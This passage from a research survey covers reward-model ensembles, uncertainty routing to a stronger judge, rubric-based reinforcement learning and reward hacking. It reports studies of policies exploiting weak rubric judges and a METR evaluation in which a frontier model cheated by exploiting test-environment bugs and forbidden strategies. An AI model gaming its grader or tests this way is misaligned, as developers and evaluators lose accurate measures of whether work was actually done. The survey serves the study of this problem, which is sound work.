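Hossain and colleagues also tried rules that discount agreement between judges with correlated errors. They used a small set of trusted labels to train a selector that chose between these rules and plain majority voting. The selector chose majority voting on each of eight factuality datasets. Similarly, the mean was hard to beat for reward-model ensembles.

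These panels evaluated responses and did not supply a training reward. Training against their scores would probably make matters worse, because a policy that finds an error shared by the whole panel gets a high score from every member.

### Sending hard cases to a stronger judge

A system can also use a reward model's uncertainty to decide when to consult a stronger judge. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) combines a fast preference model with DeepSeek-R1, a slower judge that reasons before it answers. The fast model reads two responses together and estimates the difference between their rewards, so it has no arbitrary zero point for each prompt.

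The model returns a reward difference $g$ and an uncertainty

$$u = \sqrt{1+\lambda\,\phi^\top\Sigma\,\phi},$$

where $\phi$ is the list of features for the pair, $\lambda$ is a scaling factor, and $\Sigma$ shrinks in the directions that the training pairs covered. This is close to the Bayesian linear head, applied to pairs. The prediction is $g/u$. With $g=2$ and $u=1.3$, the estimated chance that the first response is better falls from 88% to 82%.

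If $u$ exceeds a threshold, DeepSeek-R1 compares the two responses instead. Xu and colleagues base this decision on $u$ and ignore how close $g$ is to zero, because a value near zero may reflect real disagreement among people, which a stronger judge cannot resolve. Each response's training signal is its average advantage over the other responses to the same prompt.

They tested this on RM-Bench, a set of comparisons in which differences in style can mislead a reward model. Random routing sent the same number of pairs to the judge regardless of uncertainty.

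| Share of pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Accuracy, most uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| All | 88.1% | 88.1% |

So 44% of the calls produced about 69% of the possible gain. The judge also took longer on the uncertain pairs, so counting calls overstates the savings. On RewardBench, sending the most uncertain 24% of pairs to the judge took as long as sending a random 42.5%, and the accuracies were 90.6% and 89.1%, respectively.

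The effect on a trained policy was smaller. Xu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and sent up to 18% of the pairs to the judge. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended requests, the win rate was 29.8% with uncertainty routing, 28.5% with random routing and 28.1% with no judge. With random routing of 6.4% of the pairs, the win rate was 26.5%, lower than with no judge. Since a few verdicts from a better judge should not lower the win rate, differences of a point or two may be noise. Strong judge models also scored the benchmark, so a bias they share with DeepSeek-R1 could go undetected.

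Routing among judges requires a measure of each judge's confidence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that a cheap judge should seek further guidance when it needs it, but notes that language models report their uncertainty unreliably. Hahami and colleagues nonetheless suggest asking AI judges for a confidence score, which would give more detailed training labels than a choice alone.

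Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested routing uncertain cases from a classifier to a language-model judge. They used two classifiers, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. On most of the benchmarks with graded criteria, the classifiers' confidence indicated which of their answers were likely to be wrong. But the language-model judges repeated 96.0% of the errors that Jev was most confident about, compared with 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Routing gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with the thresholds set in hindsight. The main benefit was lower cost, since the language-model judges cost 16 to 357 times as much as the classifiers.

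The two results are consistent. DeepSeek-R1 was far more accurate than the fast model on RM-Bench, so it could correct many of the fast model's errors. The judges in the later study were seldom right where the classifiers were wrong. They agreed with one another more than with the human ratings, so some of the shared errors may come from rating conventions missing from the rubrics.

### Rubrics under optimization

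A rubric adds a second source of uncertainty. The judge may mark a criterion wrongly, and the rubric may also leave out something that matters.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured both. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models that were not used in training checked the judge's marks. Every 25 steps, the team calculated the share of criteria newly credited to the policy that all three frontier models rejected.

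With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. The weak judge made about seven times as many such errors, but both judges made the same kinds of error in nearly the same proportions, which suggests that combining them in a panel may not help much.

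Using a stronger judge did not make up for criteria missing from the rubric. After training with that judge, frontier models that graded by the rubric preferred the trained policy, while frontier models that saw no rubric preferred the model it started from. Completeness had improved, but factual correctness, conciseness and relevance had declined. Even perfect agreement among judges that use the same rubric does not show whether the rubric is missing a criterion.

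Yang, Guo and colleagues (*Rubric Dropout*, 2026) score responses at each training step on a random subset of the rubric's criteria, and call this an implicit ensemble. All responses to a prompt are scored on the same subset, so their scores remain comparable. The method adds no judge calls, whereas the stronger model they used for checking cost 20 times as much as the training judge.

With an 8-billion-parameter policy, the stronger model's score late in training averaged 57.4 on science questions when half the criteria were dropped, and 50.4 with the full rubric. On medical questions the averages were 30.1 and 28.2. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout, compared with 21.5 without. The policy trained on the full rubric peaked at 67.5 on science, so stopping its training at that point would have beaten dropout's late average by about ten points. Dropout resembles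 the mean rule for ensembles, because it averages over subsets of criteria without penalizing disagreement between them. Every subset also comes from the same rubric and judge, so it misses whatever they both miss.

Deciding when to stop training normally requires the expensive judges. Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper signal in the policy itself. They sampled responses with the rubric in the prompt and measured how much less probable those responses were under the policy when the rubric was removed. In all four main runs, this gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the point where the frontier models' score peaked. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training starts.

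### What a test program leaves open

Suppose a developer wants a program that prices parcels, and the developer writes tests only for parcels of up to 20 kilograms. One program is right at every weight, and another is right only up to 20 kilograms. Both pass every test on every run. If five copies of the test program scored either one, the variance of their scores would be zero.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026), an essay on a researcher's blog, describes such checkers as crude heuristics that stand in for a very complex wish. They score an honest answer and a hacked one the same. The score is certain here, but what the developer meant by it is not.

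Inverse reward design addressed this case, and its posterior stays the same as its prior wherever the designer's testing gave no evidence. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the developer wants correct prices at every weight and a 10% chance that only light parcels matter. These odds don't change if the developer tried out programs only on light parcels. If a program that fails on heavy parcels is worth 0 under the broader intention and 1 under the narrower one, its expected true reward is 0.1, compared with 1 for the fully correct program, although the test program gives both a reward of 1.

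No well-known work applies this inference to test programs or rubrics, though a less prominent one may. The closest work is probably *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2026), which uses Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to infer a distribution over a language model's objectives and narrows it with successive rounds of evidence. That evidence is the model's behaviour, so the method estimates what the model is pursuing but not what the developer wanted. OpenAI's alignment team instead starts from a reward model and searches for a written rubric that agrees with the reward model's choices as often as possible.

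Several obstacles seem to stand in the way of the full inference.

- It needs a prior over intentions. In Lavaland the candidates were weights on a few features, but a developer's possible wishes about a program have no such short description. A language model could propose a hundred candidate rubrics for each task. It would bring its own biases to them, and the posterior could only choose among the candidates on offer.
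- It needs a prediction of what the policy would do under each reward that the developer might have written. Done exactly, that means a separate reinforcement-learning run for every alternative test program. A cheaper stand-in would sample 64 responses once, score them under each alternative and take each one's favourite. That imitates mild optimization, and the worst errors tend to appear under strong optimization.
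- It assumes that someone watched the resulting behaviour and approved of it. Mahmoud and colleagues trained on 12,519 medical prompts, each with its own rubric. Yang and colleagues note that generic criteria creep in at such a scale. A criterion that nobody checked against behaviour is weak evidence of anyone's wishes, which in the 2017 model would mean a small $\beta$.

Even a good posterior would leave the parcel problem half solved, because something still has to determine whether a program prices heavy parcels correctly.

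### GPT-5.6 Sol and the meaning of a pass

When one of the most capable models passes a test, it may have done the task as intended or it may have cheated. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up.

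| Treatment of the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The estimate changes by a factor of more than 20 depending on what counts as a success, and rerunning the scoring programs would not narrow that range. The tasks were an evaluation, so the result does not establish how training produced the behaviour. METR also says that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often models cheat. The result does show that a frontier model of mid-2026 still pursued the score in many cases where that meant not doing the task as intended.

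OpenAI calls a model reward-seeking if it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Such a model could get high scores that every judge agrees on.

### What developers have disclosed

Company researchers wrote several of these studies. Some of Xu's co-authors work at Amazon, Mahmoud and colleagues work at Scale AI, and the 2023 tests of varied pretraining seeds came from Google. These papers describe experiments and are poor evidence of how any company trains its products.

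OpenAI's account of the withdrawn GPT-4o update is more direct evidence, but the update's click-based signal and main reward signal measure different things, so they are not an ensemble. These accounts do not show whether anyone has trained a commercial model on the averaged scores of a reward-model ensemble, or with a penalty where the ensemble's members disagreed.
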